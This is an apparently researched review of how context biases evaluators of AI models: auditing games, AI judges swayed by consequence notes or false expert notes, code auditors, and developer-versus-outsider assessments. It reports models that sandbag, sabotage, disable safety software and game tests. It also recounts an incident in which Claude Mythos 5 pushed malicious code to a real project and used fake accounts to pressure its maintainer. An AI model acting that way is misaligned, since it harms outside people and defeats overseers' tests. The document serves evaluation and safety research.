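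An automated auditor called Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher who reviews such results in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review these. He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the decoys. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32.

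The overall report and average scores from Petri, the automated auditor, exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri almost always noted the sabotage in its summaries of individual conversations, but this evidence was lost when it combined thousands of results. All five models, including the decoys, behaved more erratically than Anthropic's released models, so the saboteurs' averages didn't stand out. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

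This result supports having a person check an automated audit. But the researcher also knew that the goal was to decide whether each model was a saboteur, while Petri ran with ordinary audit settings, in which sabotage is one concern among many. Someone looking for saboteurs knows that one clear example matters more than an average. Some of the researcher's advantage may therefore have come from knowing the goal, and a fairer comparison would give Petri the same goal.

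### Knowing the type of flaw

An auditor who knows which type of flaw to look for has inside knowledge that someone auditing a new model would usually lack. The games gave auditors different amounts of this knowledge.

| Game | What the auditors knew about the flaw | What else they had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, Teams 1–3 | Something was concerning | Weights and training data | All three found it |
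| Marks and colleagues, Team 4 | Something was concerning, then one symptom | Prompts and replies | Not found |
| Taylor and colleagues | Some models might be sandbagging | Weights and a harmless model for comparison | 1 of 5 correct, then 2 of 5 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Some models might be saboteurs | An automated auditor's results | 5 of 5 correct |

These results are not directly comparable. The sandbagging auditors knew the type of flaw and still did worst, but they also had the hardest task. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weaker model, whereas the saboteurs sometimes disabled safety software or wrote about their plans.

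The tasks also differed. Taylor and colleagues point out in their commentary that an auditor looking for a hidden objective must choose among many hypotheses, whereas an auditor looking for sandbagging must weigh the evidence for one hypothesis fixed in advance. The main danger in the first task is never thinking of the right hypothesis, as happened to Team 4, while in the second the auditor may start to see sandbagging everywhere, as happened with Yew. Telling auditors the type of flaw could therefore reduce missed failures but increase false alarms, and only a game with decoys would reveal that increase.

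AI judges can make similar false matches. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) told a judge which secret behaviour to look for in a model's answers, then checked the judge on an ordinary model with no planted behaviour. When pressed to name a hidden goal, this model often made one up, such as keeping users engaged. The judge counted 9% of its answers as confessions to secretly wanting users' emotional attachment, and 6.5% as confessions to secret self-promotion. For the other 12 behaviours, false matches stayed at or below 1.5% in a similar check, so the problem was limited to behaviours that resemble what an ordinary model might invent. Prasanna and colleagues also tested whether real confessions would help an auditor who didn't know the behaviour. They gave a second AI three answers at a time from models that did have secrets,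 and it named at least the right topic 38% of the time.

An older experiment compared human participants who knew a model's flaw with those who did not. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo et al., 2022) studied *spurious signals*, features that happen to coincide with the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with it. For example, a model might learn to recognise a disease from a hospital's label on an X-ray. The paper tested several methods meant to explain a model's decisions, and participants used the explanations to decide how strongly to recommend a model.

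Only one of the methods, TCAV, led participants to clearly reject the models that relied on the spurious signal, and only when participants already knew about the signal. TCAV measures how much a model relies on a concept that the user names, so it is most useful to someone who already suspects the right concept.

Other auditing studies should at least state what they told their auditors. *Distill to Detect* (2026) does this well. Its AI auditors knew they were looking for a biased preference, but not whether it concerned animals, soft drinks or anything else. They had the same instructions before and after the researchers applied a method for making hidden biases easier to see, so the instructions can't explain the improvement. The success rates might still be lower for auditors who didn't know the type of flaw. Narrow instructions can also make auditors less effective. In *Agentic Discovery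 of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026), AI agents tended to find fewer unknown software defects when they were told to pursue three named objectives and ignore all others.

### Repeating the game with AI auditors

A human team can play an auditing game only once, because it can't forget the answer. An AI auditor can start each attempt with no memory of the last, so researchers can change one piece of information they give it and run the same audit again.

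In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Their AI auditor knew that each model had a hidden behaviour but not which one. It made 16 attempts per model with each set of tools and ended every attempt with ten guesses at the behaviour.

An attempt counted as successful if any of the ten guesses was right, so the auditor could make nine false accusations without penalty. There were also no decoys. The success rates therefore measure how often the auditor thought of the right answer, not how often it would accuse a harmless model.

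With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used a helper model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for reading or changing the model's internals helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. This is a reason not to assume that Team 4 needed access to the weights, although a stronger auditor might make better use of them.

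Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a hypothesis was easier than coming up with it. Some models cheated on programming problems by writing code that only passed the specific tests. An internal tool showed features related to programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the auditor had summaries that clearly described a model growing more enthusiastic over the course of conversations. It mistook this for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and missed the planted behaviour.

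In some attempts, the auditor could read those summaries of an earlier automated audit by Petri, much as a new tester might read the previous team's report. Access to them slightly reduced the overall success rate, from 35.5% to 30.9%.

The average combines large effects in opposite directions. When the model agreed with users even if they were wrong, the auditor identified the behaviour in 17 of 64 attempts without the earlier results and 41 of 64 with them. But when the model withheld information from users who might harm animals, the earlier results reduced the auditor's successes from 60 of 64 to 37. When the auditor read the summaries, it sent the model only about a third as many test messages, and in half of those attempts it used the messages to check ideas taken from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. It almost never raised such ideas without the summaries.

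This is direct evidence that earlier results can narrow an evaluator's search, at least for one AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The overall drop is small and comes from only 14 behaviours, so it might disappear with a different selection. The stronger evidence is that the auditor searched less and looked where the previous auditor had looked.

Human auditors might react in the same way, but the available evidence doesn't show whether they do. In *Research sabotage in ML codebases*, people received an AI's audit of research code and then searched the code for sabotage. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.68 at telling sabotaged code from honest code, compared with 0.77 for the best AI auditor. Because they had the AI's report, we can't tell from their score whether the report helped them or kept them from looking elsewhere.

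## Are AI judges swayed by what they are told about the system?

An AI judge can be run without memory of earlier cases, so researchers can show it the same output with and without some extra information and attribute any consistent difference in its judgments to that information. Several experiments from 2026 used this design and provide the most controlled evidence available on how context affects judging.

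### What depends on the score

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges change their verdicts when they know the consequences. The researchers assembled 1,520 responses to questions from three existing test sets and fixed them before any judging began. The responses included good answers, refusals, subtly harmful or misleading answers, and openly harmful ones. Three language models, none at the frontier, labelled each response safe or unsafe.

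Each judge saw every response four times. The first time, it had only a generic instruction. The other three times, it also had a different short note, which said that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be shut down, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users. The *verdict shift* is the percentage of responses a judge calls unsafe with the note, minus the percentage without it. A negative shift means the judge was more lenient with the note.

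The largest shift in the main results came from a small version of DeepSeek-R1 judging the subtly harmful responses in the HarmBench test set. It called 33.1% of them unsafe without a note and 23.3% after reading that high scores would lead to wide deployment, a drop of 9.8 percentage points, or about 15 responses out of 150. The average drops across the two safety test sets were much smaller, ranging from 2.2 to 3.5 points depending on the judge and the note.

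Gupta and colleagues found that AI judges demanded more evidence before flagging a model when told it was about to reach millions of people. They had predicted the opposite, because missing a failure does more harm when more people use the model. They speculate that training models to please people makes them lenient judges whenever something is at stake. But the effect could also come from adding any text about an important evaluation. The study had no comparison note of similar length that left out the consequences, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

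The notes seem to have changed the judges' threshold more than their skill. When subtly harmful HarmBench responses are counted as failures and good answers as acceptable, the note about retraining lowered the hit rate of another judge, Qwen2.5-72B, from 38.7% to 32.7% and its false-alarm rate from 10.0% to 7.3%. Its skill (d′) stayed at about 1.0, while its threshold (c) rose from 0.78 to 0.95. In the peak case, d′ changed too, falling from 0.88 to 0.67, but with only 150 responses of each kind, a drop of that size could easily be chance.

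These calculations assume that the labels are right. The researchers labeled a response subtly harmful if they had prompted a model to write something subtly harmful. When the judges were given no note, they called fewer than half of those responses in the safety test sets unsafe. Some of the lenient verdicts may have been correct.

### How strong are the statistics?

The two safety test sets, four kinds of response, three judges and three notes make 72 combinations. Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of them shifted towards leniency, which would be very unlikely if lenient and strict shifts were equally likely. However, they counted combinations with no change as lenient. Their detailed results show 46 lenient shifts, 16 strict ones and 10 with no change, so the count should be 56 even with the unchanged combinations included.

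With ties excluded, 46 lenient shifts out of 62 would still be very unlikely by chance. The bigger problem is that the combinations aren't independent, because each set of verdicts made without a note is the baseline for three shifts. If a judge was by chance slightly strict in one baseline run, all three notes would appear to make it more lenient.

There are only 24 baselines. Averaging the three shifts from each baseline gives 17 that lean towards leniency, 5 towards strictness and 2 with no change. Chance alone would produce a result at least that lenient about 0.8% of the time. The leniency is therefore probably real, but nearly all the evidence for it comes from HarmBench, where 30 combinations shifted towards leniency and 3 towards strictness. On WildGuard, the other safety test set, 16 shifted towards leniency and 13 towards strictness.

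Gupta and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-R1 did not mention the consequences in its written reasoning for any of 4,560 judgements. They searched the reasoning for keywords such as "retrain" and "decommission", a method that would miss a remark such as "since this is an official audit". The search also may not have worked as intended, because it found no matches even for ordinary words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently". Those words would probably appear a few times in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, whether or not the judge was thinking about the note.

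Better evidence that judges leave out what influenced them comes from *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), in which Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues had six models choose between pairs of texts with invented labels and explain each choice. When the researchers swapped the labels "new (2025)" and "old (1950)" on pieces of creative writing, the rate at which Claude 3 Haiku chose the first piece changed by 71 percentage points, but none of its explanations mentioned the date. On factual answers, where age might be a fair reason for doubt, Gemma-3-27B's rate changed by 37 points, and 46% of its explanations mentioned the date. The explanations were short, so a model may have considered the date without mentioning it, but evaluators still can't rely on a judge's stated reasons to reveal a bias.

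### A false note from an expert

The judges in these experiments could only read. A judge that can check the facts for itself should be harder to mislead, and *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this. Its judges assessed whether AI agents had completed tasks such as moving customer records into a database. The judges had the full record of the agent's work and could run code, query the database and open files. Automatic checks included with the tasks determined the correct verdicts.

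Each judge assessed a task three times without a note, and the majority verdict counted as its answer. It then assessed the task three more times after reading a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The conclusion in the note was therefore correct exactly when the judge's original answer was wrong.

| Judge | Correct verdicts without a note | Overturned by the false note | Accuracy without a note | Accuracy with false notes only | Accuracy with false and true notes |
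|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 747 | 287 (38%) | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 731 | 78 (11%) | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 707 | 169 (24%) | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 691 | 196 (28%) | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 40%" matches the result for Opus 4.7. Opus was the most accurate judge without a note and the least accurate with false notes, so a developer who chose a judge by its accuracy without notes would have picked the one that was easiest to mislead. The rates also varied widely across the five sets of tasks, from 3% for Sonnet on software repairs to 77% for Qwen3 on databases, though the latter is only 36 of 47 verdicts. Sonnet's 3% may understate how easily it is misled, because it was judging repairs it had done itself.

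The judges also reversed 8% of their correct verdicts after reading a note from someone who had "only skimmed" the work and thought the verdict might be different, compared with 26% after the confident expert's note. Some of those reversals might have happened on a rerun without any note.

Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful reversals into three failure modes:

- In *over-trust*, the judge investigates properly, reaches the right conclusion and then defers to the note. One judge confirmed that all 200 customer records had arrived in the database, but failed the agent because the expert had.
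- In *hallucination*, the judge invents evidence or a requirement. One task called for three distinct keyboard macros. The judge found three, then marked the agent down because two of them weren't "meaningful", which the task had never required.
- In *under-investigation*, the judge stops at the first sign that the note is right. An agent had analysed 12 made-up employees instead of the roughly 300,000 in the real database. Without a note, the judge discovered this after 30 uses of its tools. After reading that the work was complete, it stopped at 11 and gave the agent 95%.

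Over-trust accounted for 75% of Opus's harmful reversals and 67% of Sonnet's, while the two other judges' failures were more evenly spread. If that is right, telling the Claude judges to investigate more would not help much, because they usually had the evidence already. They were more likely to reverse a correct verdict when they took more steps, although the correlation was weak and difficult cases may simply take longer. Three AI models that knew the correct verdicts classified the failures. One of them was Opus 4.7, which also broke ties, so it was partly classifying its own mistakes.

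### Why false notes of failure did more damage

On four of the five sets of tasks, judges were more likely to reject good work after a note falsely reporting failure than to approve bad work after a note falsely reporting success. The rates were 61% and 34% on database tasks, for example, and 53% and 14% on web research.

The wording of the notes may explain part of this. In the note of failure, the judge read that the agent had left *some* requirements unmet, and in the note of success, that it had met *all* of them. A judge can reject the claim of success by finding one clear fault. To reject the claim of failure, it has to rule out any fault, and a long piece of work nearly always contains something to quibble about. In one case, an agent had cited a web page in a footnote without giving its address. The judge accepted the footnote when given no note, but failed the agent for it after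 reading that the work was incomplete.

Software repairs were the exception, with false notes of success overturning 36% of correct verdicts, compared with 21% for notes of failure. Brown and colleagues suspect this was partly because the agents' records contained passing tests, which made a claim of success easier to believe. They also suggest the judges may have seen this widely used test set in training.

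A false note of failure produces false alarms, which waste safety evaluators' time, though they usually come to light when somebody investigates. But if a false note of success hides a failure, evaluators may never look at that transcript again.

The wording of the note also mattered. In a further test, the researchers gave Sonnet notes about certain types of error and measured how many additional types it then marked as present. Sonnet marked 46% to 65% of the types it had previously left unmarked when they stated that the agent had made the errors, but only 22% to 24% when they asked it to check for them. In separate comparisons, attributing the claim to an expert had about twice the effect of attributing it to an earlier AI judge (80% and 38%), and "definitely" had nearly three times the effect of "possibly" (62% and 22%). Nobody had established which errors the agents had really made,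 so these figures measure influence, not accuracy. They suggest that a briefing would bias a judge less if it presented earlier findings as questions to check.

### Can a judge learn to disregard the note?

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet. In this test, when notes contradicted the judge, it abandoned 18% of its correct verdicts and corrected 30% of its wrong ones.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
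|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Guidance written from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass to catch unsupported verdicts of failure | 16% | 29% |

The warning reduced the bias most, but the judge also lost more than half of its corrections. Brown and colleagues conclude that judges need to learn how to weigh earlier opinions, not simply lose access to them. About a third of the corrections across the four judges came from better investigation, which is worth keeping.

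Going by the figures, though, this judge does better with the warning. Suppose Sonnet is right about 75 tasks out of 100 and a note contradicts it every time. Without the warning, it loses 13.5 correct verdicts and gains 7.5, which leaves 69. With the warning, it loses about 4 and gains 3, which leaves about 74. Removing the note leaves 75. A real reviewer who was usually right would contradict the judge mainly where it was wrong, so that reviewer's note could be worth keeping. The researchers wrote the warning knowing the kind of note it had to counter, so it might work less well against other kinds of context.

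### Code auditors and earlier verdicts

Experiments on AI code auditors test more directly whether context changes a judge's threshold for reporting a flaw or its skill at detecting one. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) had eight models examine 435 pieces of code with a security flaw and 435 without. They kept the code the same and varied what the models were told about its author, the purpose of the review, or the result of an earlier automated check.

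The earlier result often made a large difference. LLaMA 3.3 caught 41 percentage points more of the flaws when told that the check had marked the code vulnerable than when told that it had marked the code safe. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was 28 points. GPT 5.2 caught 9 points fewer when told the code had been marked vulnerable.

Hit rates and false-alarm rates moved together, whatever information the models were given. Across models and types of information, a one-point change in the hit rate came with a change of about 0.99 points in the false-alarm rate. Shahriar and colleagues compare this to turning a volume knob. The models became more or less likely to flag code but no better at recognising flaws, which is consistent with a shift in criterion.

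But these models had little ability to detect flawed code in the first place. Only 49% to 55% of the code they flagged was really flawed, and flagging at random would have achieved 50%. The experiment shows that context can change how readily a weak judge flags code, but it can't show how context would affect a good judge's ability to tell flawed code from sound code.

GPT 5.2 also flagged some flawed code for the wrong reasons. When it was told that a senior security engineer had written the code, it flagged nine flawed pieces that it had passed without being told this, but it correctly identified the flaw in only two of them. In several others, it described a problem that didn't exist. A safety evaluator who counted only the flags would record nine more flaws found, and the developer might then try to fix the wrong things.

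Information about the author changed which flaws Claude caught, but had almost no effect on average. Claude caught 12 flaws only when told the author was junior and 15 only when told the author was senior, so the changes nearly cancelled out. This information affected detection about twice as much for flaws that required reasoning about what a program does as for flaws with a recognisable pattern. Fingerprint comparisons were likewise easier to sway when the prints were ambiguous.

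In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave code auditors notes from an analysis tool about specific lines of code. Some notes were true, some falsely assured the auditor that a missing safety check was present, and some falsely warned that an existing check was missing. A change in auditors' willingness to flag code does not explain the results, because it would make false assurances and false alarms push verdicts equally hard in opposite directions.

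One model, deepseek-chat, caught 75% of the flaws when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances. False alarms, however, raised its success rate at clearing sound code from 67% to 79%. It looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. Liu and Gao then ran a follow-up with seven other models, having fixed their prediction in advance. False assurances influenced six of the seven more than false alarms did.

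The auditors could usually have spotted the false assurances. During ordinary audits, deepseek-chat disputed a note in 80% of its answers to false alarms but only 28% of its answers to false assurances. When asked to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It missed false assurances in ordinary audits mainly because it didn't check them, since being told that something is present gives an auditor less reason to search for it than being told that it is missing.

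This seems to conflict with Brown and colleagues' finding that false notes of failure did more damage. The results probably differ because Liu and Gao's notes were more specific. Their false alarms pointed to a particular line, where the auditor could see that the check existed. Brown and colleagues' expert never identified the unmet requirement, so the judge had no single fact it could use to refute the claim. No experiment has yet varied both how specific a note is and whether it is favorable or unfavorable.

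A developer's briefing is likely to contain assurances, for example that a filter covers a certain kind of request or that the previous team tested an area thoroughly. Liu and Gao's results suggest verifying these in a separate step before the judge relies on them. On 300 new pairs of functions, this step raised the share of flaws that deepseek-chat caught under false assurances from 54% to 66%. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been chance. Presenting assurances as claims to verify within the audit itself initially produced a larger gain of 18 points, but on new code the gain was much smaller and not statistically significant.

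Judges can also pick up context that nobody intended to give them. Contrast Security's *Contaminated by Design* describes a test in which three AI reviewers each flagged the same critical flaw in a piece of software. A coordinating agent dismissed all three findings because it inferred that the flaw was intentional from a folder called "vulnfactory", the name of the company's research project on vulnerabilities. After the company renamed the folder "work", the agent accepted the findings. Although the agent had good reason to think it was in a test, the flaw was real. This is a single anecdote from a security vendor, but it illustrates how a judge can excuse a failure because it believes the failure was intended.

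### Information that judges need but don't use

The judges in these experiments mostly reacted too strongly to context. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) had 13 models judge whether users' requests were safe and found the opposite problem, with judges reacting too weakly to context they should have used.

The researchers changed the safety policy given to the judges. One version classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classified even neutral questions about sensitive topics as unsafe. On a set of requests in four languages, the new policies required changing more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5% on average. They were also about as accurate with no policy as with the standard one. They seem to have applied the idea of safety they had learnt in training, regardless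 of the policy they were given.

Misunderstanding the rules was not the main reason. The judges changed more than twice as many verdicts when the researchers kept the same rules but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 1" and "category 2". Most judges also easily applied an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. However, the Claude models and a few others got many cases wrong under that policy when the requests were harmful in the ordinary sense.

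Explanations of unfamiliar terms helped somewhat more. On 194 requests that used recent slang or referred to recent events, a short explanation raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The F1 score reflects both missed failures and false alarms. On the requests in four languages, explanations did not consistently help, probably because the judges already knew most of the terms. Irrelevant explanations did little harm.

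Judges that ignore a policy and judges that defer to a stranger's verdict may be more alike than they seem. A judge can simply adopt the conclusion in an expert's note, but it has to apply a new policy's rule against its training. If this is right, a full briefing could give an AI judge the developer's opinion of the system but not the developer's standards. However, Alloula and colleagues did not test expert notes and Brown and colleagues did not test new policies, so the comparison is between different models doing different tasks.

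Giving judges the correct answer clearly improves their ratings. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had four models rate answers on a five-point scale, knowing themselves which answers were right. Without the correct answer, the judges rated right answers 1.59 points higher than wrong ones on average. With it, the gap grew to 3.30 points. Safety evaluations seldom have an answer key. The nearest equivalent is a precise policy, and Alloula and colleagues' judges often failed to follow one.

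The same study used blinded assessment, an idea from clinical trials. Six AI judges rated identical answers with and without seeing what a group of other speakers had supposedly said about the question. One judge gave higher ratings when the group was right and lower ratings when it was wrong. Four did the opposite, and one hardly reacted on the main test set. Averaging such a panel's ratings could hide these effects.

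### What carries over to human judges

People show some of the same tendencies. Forensic examiners who knew a colleague's verdict were more likely to agree with it. Liu and Gao compare their auditors to people with *automation bias*, who follow a machine's wrong advice and miss what it doesn't flag. Either group may rely on the aid's output instead of doing the checking it was meant to support. It is therefore reasonable to expect human evaluators to accept reassuring statements about a system too readily as well, especially when the transcript is ambiguous.

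The sizes of the effects don't carry over to human readers. Developers train language models to follow the instructions in their prompts, and Brown and colleagues found that the expert's note had about twice as much effect when placed with those instructions as in the middle of the agent's record. People may not have an equivalent weakness, and they could also ask the expert which requirement the agent had missed.

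In other respects, people may be more biased than these experiments suggest. Gupta and colleagues told their judges what would happen to another model, and the judges had nothing to gain or lose. A human evaluator may lose a contract or delay a colleague's product, so the small average shifts in that study don't indicate how large the effect of a real conflict of interest would be. But people may adapt to new policies more easily than the judges did, because the judges' resistance seems to come from their safety training.

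If a developer uses one AI judge for thousands of transcripts, any bias that a briefing creates will affect all of them. Human reviewers with different leanings might disagree, which would show that something was wrong.

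## Do developers judge their own systems differently from outsiders?

Developers know best what they wanted their systems to do, and have the most to lose from a bad finding. Researchers do not seem to have compared developers with outsiders in a controlled experiment, but two real cases come close. In 2025, two rival companies tested each other's models, and in 2026 a developer and a government institute analysed the same incident.

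### Two rivals test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. In *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*, OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI warned that differences in access and "deep familiarity with our own models" made a fair comparison difficult.

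A developer that knows its models well also knows which settings suit them. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model had to act as a maths tutor and guide a student without giving away the answer. OpenAI's models accept a "developer message", a separate channel for instructions that Claude doesn't have, and o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1 with it. OpenAI left it out of the main comparison to be fair to Claude, but may not have known which settings would have helped Claude. OpenAI was surprised that Sonnet 4 with step-by-step reasoning switched off did far better than Opus 4 with reasoning on.

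Familiarity can also make a developer's own models look worse. In OpenAI's instruction-conflict test, a system message sets a rule and a user spends several turns trying to get the model to break it. Human red-teamers had found these conversations by working with particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed the user messages word for word to the other models. The Claude models did slightly better than o3 and much better than OpenAI's other models, which OpenAI had expected because the test was aimed at its own models.

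Suppose two models each break the rule in 100 of 1,000 possible conversations, and both break it in 40 of the same conversations. A test built from the first model's failures would record 100 failures for that model and only 40 for the other, even though they are equally vulnerable. A test built from the second model's failures would reverse the result. Running both tests on both models would give each 140 failures and remove the distortion. Replaying a script also favours Claude, because a red-teamer talking to it would have changed tactics when something didn't work. OpenAI does not say which models its red-teamers attacked, so o3's disadvantage may have been smaller than in this example.

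Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved most robustly in Anthropic's half of the exercise, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily. Each company therefore rated a rival's model highest on some of its own tests. That counts against crude favouritism, but we would also expect this result if both companies had fitted their tests to their own models.

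The rival did not have an advantage in every test. OpenAI and Apollo Research built 13 tasks in which an AI agent could lie or break a promise to reach a goal. OpenAI developed almost all of them against its smaller reasoning models, mainly o3-mini, and ran each task 100 times per model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had almost the same results. The tasks may exploit weaknesses that most models share, or a neutral test might have shown Claude doing worse than OpenAI's models. The comparison also left out o3-mini itself, which may have affected the result.

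### Checking only the surprising results

To test jailbreaks, OpenAI took 60 forbidden requests, disguised each in about 20 ways and had an automatic grader score the answers. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly below OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the errors, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of this gap came from the grader, which tended to penalise models for declining a request by suggesting a legitimate alternative. In one case, a landlord wanted help hiding discrimination against families and disabled people. Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed. Opus 4 listed lawful ways to screen tenants, such as checking income and references, and the grader marked this as a failure. The grader made such mistakes with every model, but more often with Claude.

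OpenAI deserves credit for correcting a result that had favoured its own models. But it gives its conclusion as a judgement, without corrected scores, and does not explain how it chose which answers to read. The choice matters because rereading only the apparent failures can remove false alarms but cannot reveal failures that the grader missed.

Suppose a model really fails 100 of 1,000 tests. The grader misses 10 of those failures and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 acceptable answers.

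| Verdicts that a person rechecks | Failures reported |
|---|---|
| None | 135 |
| Only the apparent failures | 90 |
| Only the apparent passes | 145 |
| All | 100 |

A developer who rechecked the apparent failures of its own model but not those of a rival's would report 90 failures for its own model and 135 for the rival's, even if the two models behaved identically.

Rechecking only unwelcome results can bias the reported failure rate even when every recheck is complete and every correction is right. Suppose a developer expects its model to fail 10% of the time, and that this is the true rate. The grader's errors in the measured rate follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation, σ, of 3 percentage points. If the measured rate is above 10%, the developer investigates and corrects it. If it is below, the developer accepts it. Because only the errors that raise the rate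 are corrected, the average reported rate is too low by σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, which makes it 8.8%. If the developer instead corrects only the rates below 10% for a rival's identical model, that model's average will be 11.2%.

Evaluators can avoid this by deciding, before they see any scores, how many verdicts to recheck, and by choosing the same proportion at random for every model.

### One incident, two reports

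In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well several models could attack simulated computer networks. It had given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that after failing to solve one exercise by the permitted routes, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The model also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer rejected it, and AISI found no evidence of harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions across 122 runs of seven models, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

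AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer models attacked far less.

Anthropic and AISI both conceded points against their own interest, though each could have blamed the other. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI acknowledged that its test design had partly enabled the behaviour. Some of its exercises also contained mistakes that put the intended solution off limits, though these do not explain why a model would deceive a stranger.

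*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, the main AISI report (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), examined whether the model had simply mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. The researchers took the summary that Mythos 5 had written of its own work, added evidence that the maintainer was real, and let the model continue in a simulation. With about four additions, the model usually said when asked that an attack would harm a real person, but even with 16 it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. They concluded that the model had probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", accepting poor arguments that let it carry on with its task.

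The agreement between the two organisations is weaker evidence than it looks, because each team's conclusions may have influenced the other's, as happens among forensic examiners. Their researchers shared transcripts and discussed findings during the investigation, and AISI's report cites Anthropic's earlier diagnosis of similar reasoning.

AISI and Anthropic differ on why newer models attacked less often. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 8% for the older Opus 4.8, 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But the possibility of an alignment test came up in the written reasoning of Mythos 5 in only 2% of runs, and much more often in that of the newer Claude models. AISI therefore cannot tell whether the newer models behave better or just recognise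 tests better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests improved training may have contributed.

Anthropic had relevant evidence that AISI lacked. In September, Anthropic had published an assessment of four other incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests built by an outside partner. Its researchers searched their training records and found no single cause, but they did find that adding more alignment exercises to the training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. AISI's researchers write that they lacked the information about training they would need for a confident explanation. The two organisations could therefore have weighed their evidence honestly and still disagreed. But a developer also has an interest in believing that its training has fixed the problem.

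When Anthropic recreated one of its own incidents in simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The rates for the newer models are far higher than those AISI found. The tests were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that self-interest doesn't always lead a developer to find fewer failures in its own products than outsiders do.

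Researchers could help settle the dispute by changing whether a model thinks it is being tested and measuring how it behaves. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic for reporting how often Mythos 5.2 recognises tests while giving little idea of how this changes its behaviour. Outsiders would need unusual access to run the experiment well.

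### A developer changes its mind

The clearest sign of leniency is in Anthropic's first account of its own incidents. On 30 July, the company wrote that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, and that the incidents were closer to operational failures. Five days later, AISI's first report on the GitHub attack left open how far its agents had understood they were acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

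In September, Anthropic withdrew its explanation. It now thought that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and it regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said. In one new check, which resembled a blinded reading, researchers gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual commands from the incident, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during its task.

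This case does not show that developers are generally lenient. Anthropic corrected the mistake itself, and blames it on haste to disclose the incidents. Its explanation was also more plausible for those incidents than it would have been for AISI's, because Anthropic's models had read that they had no internet access, whereas AISI had deliberately provided it.

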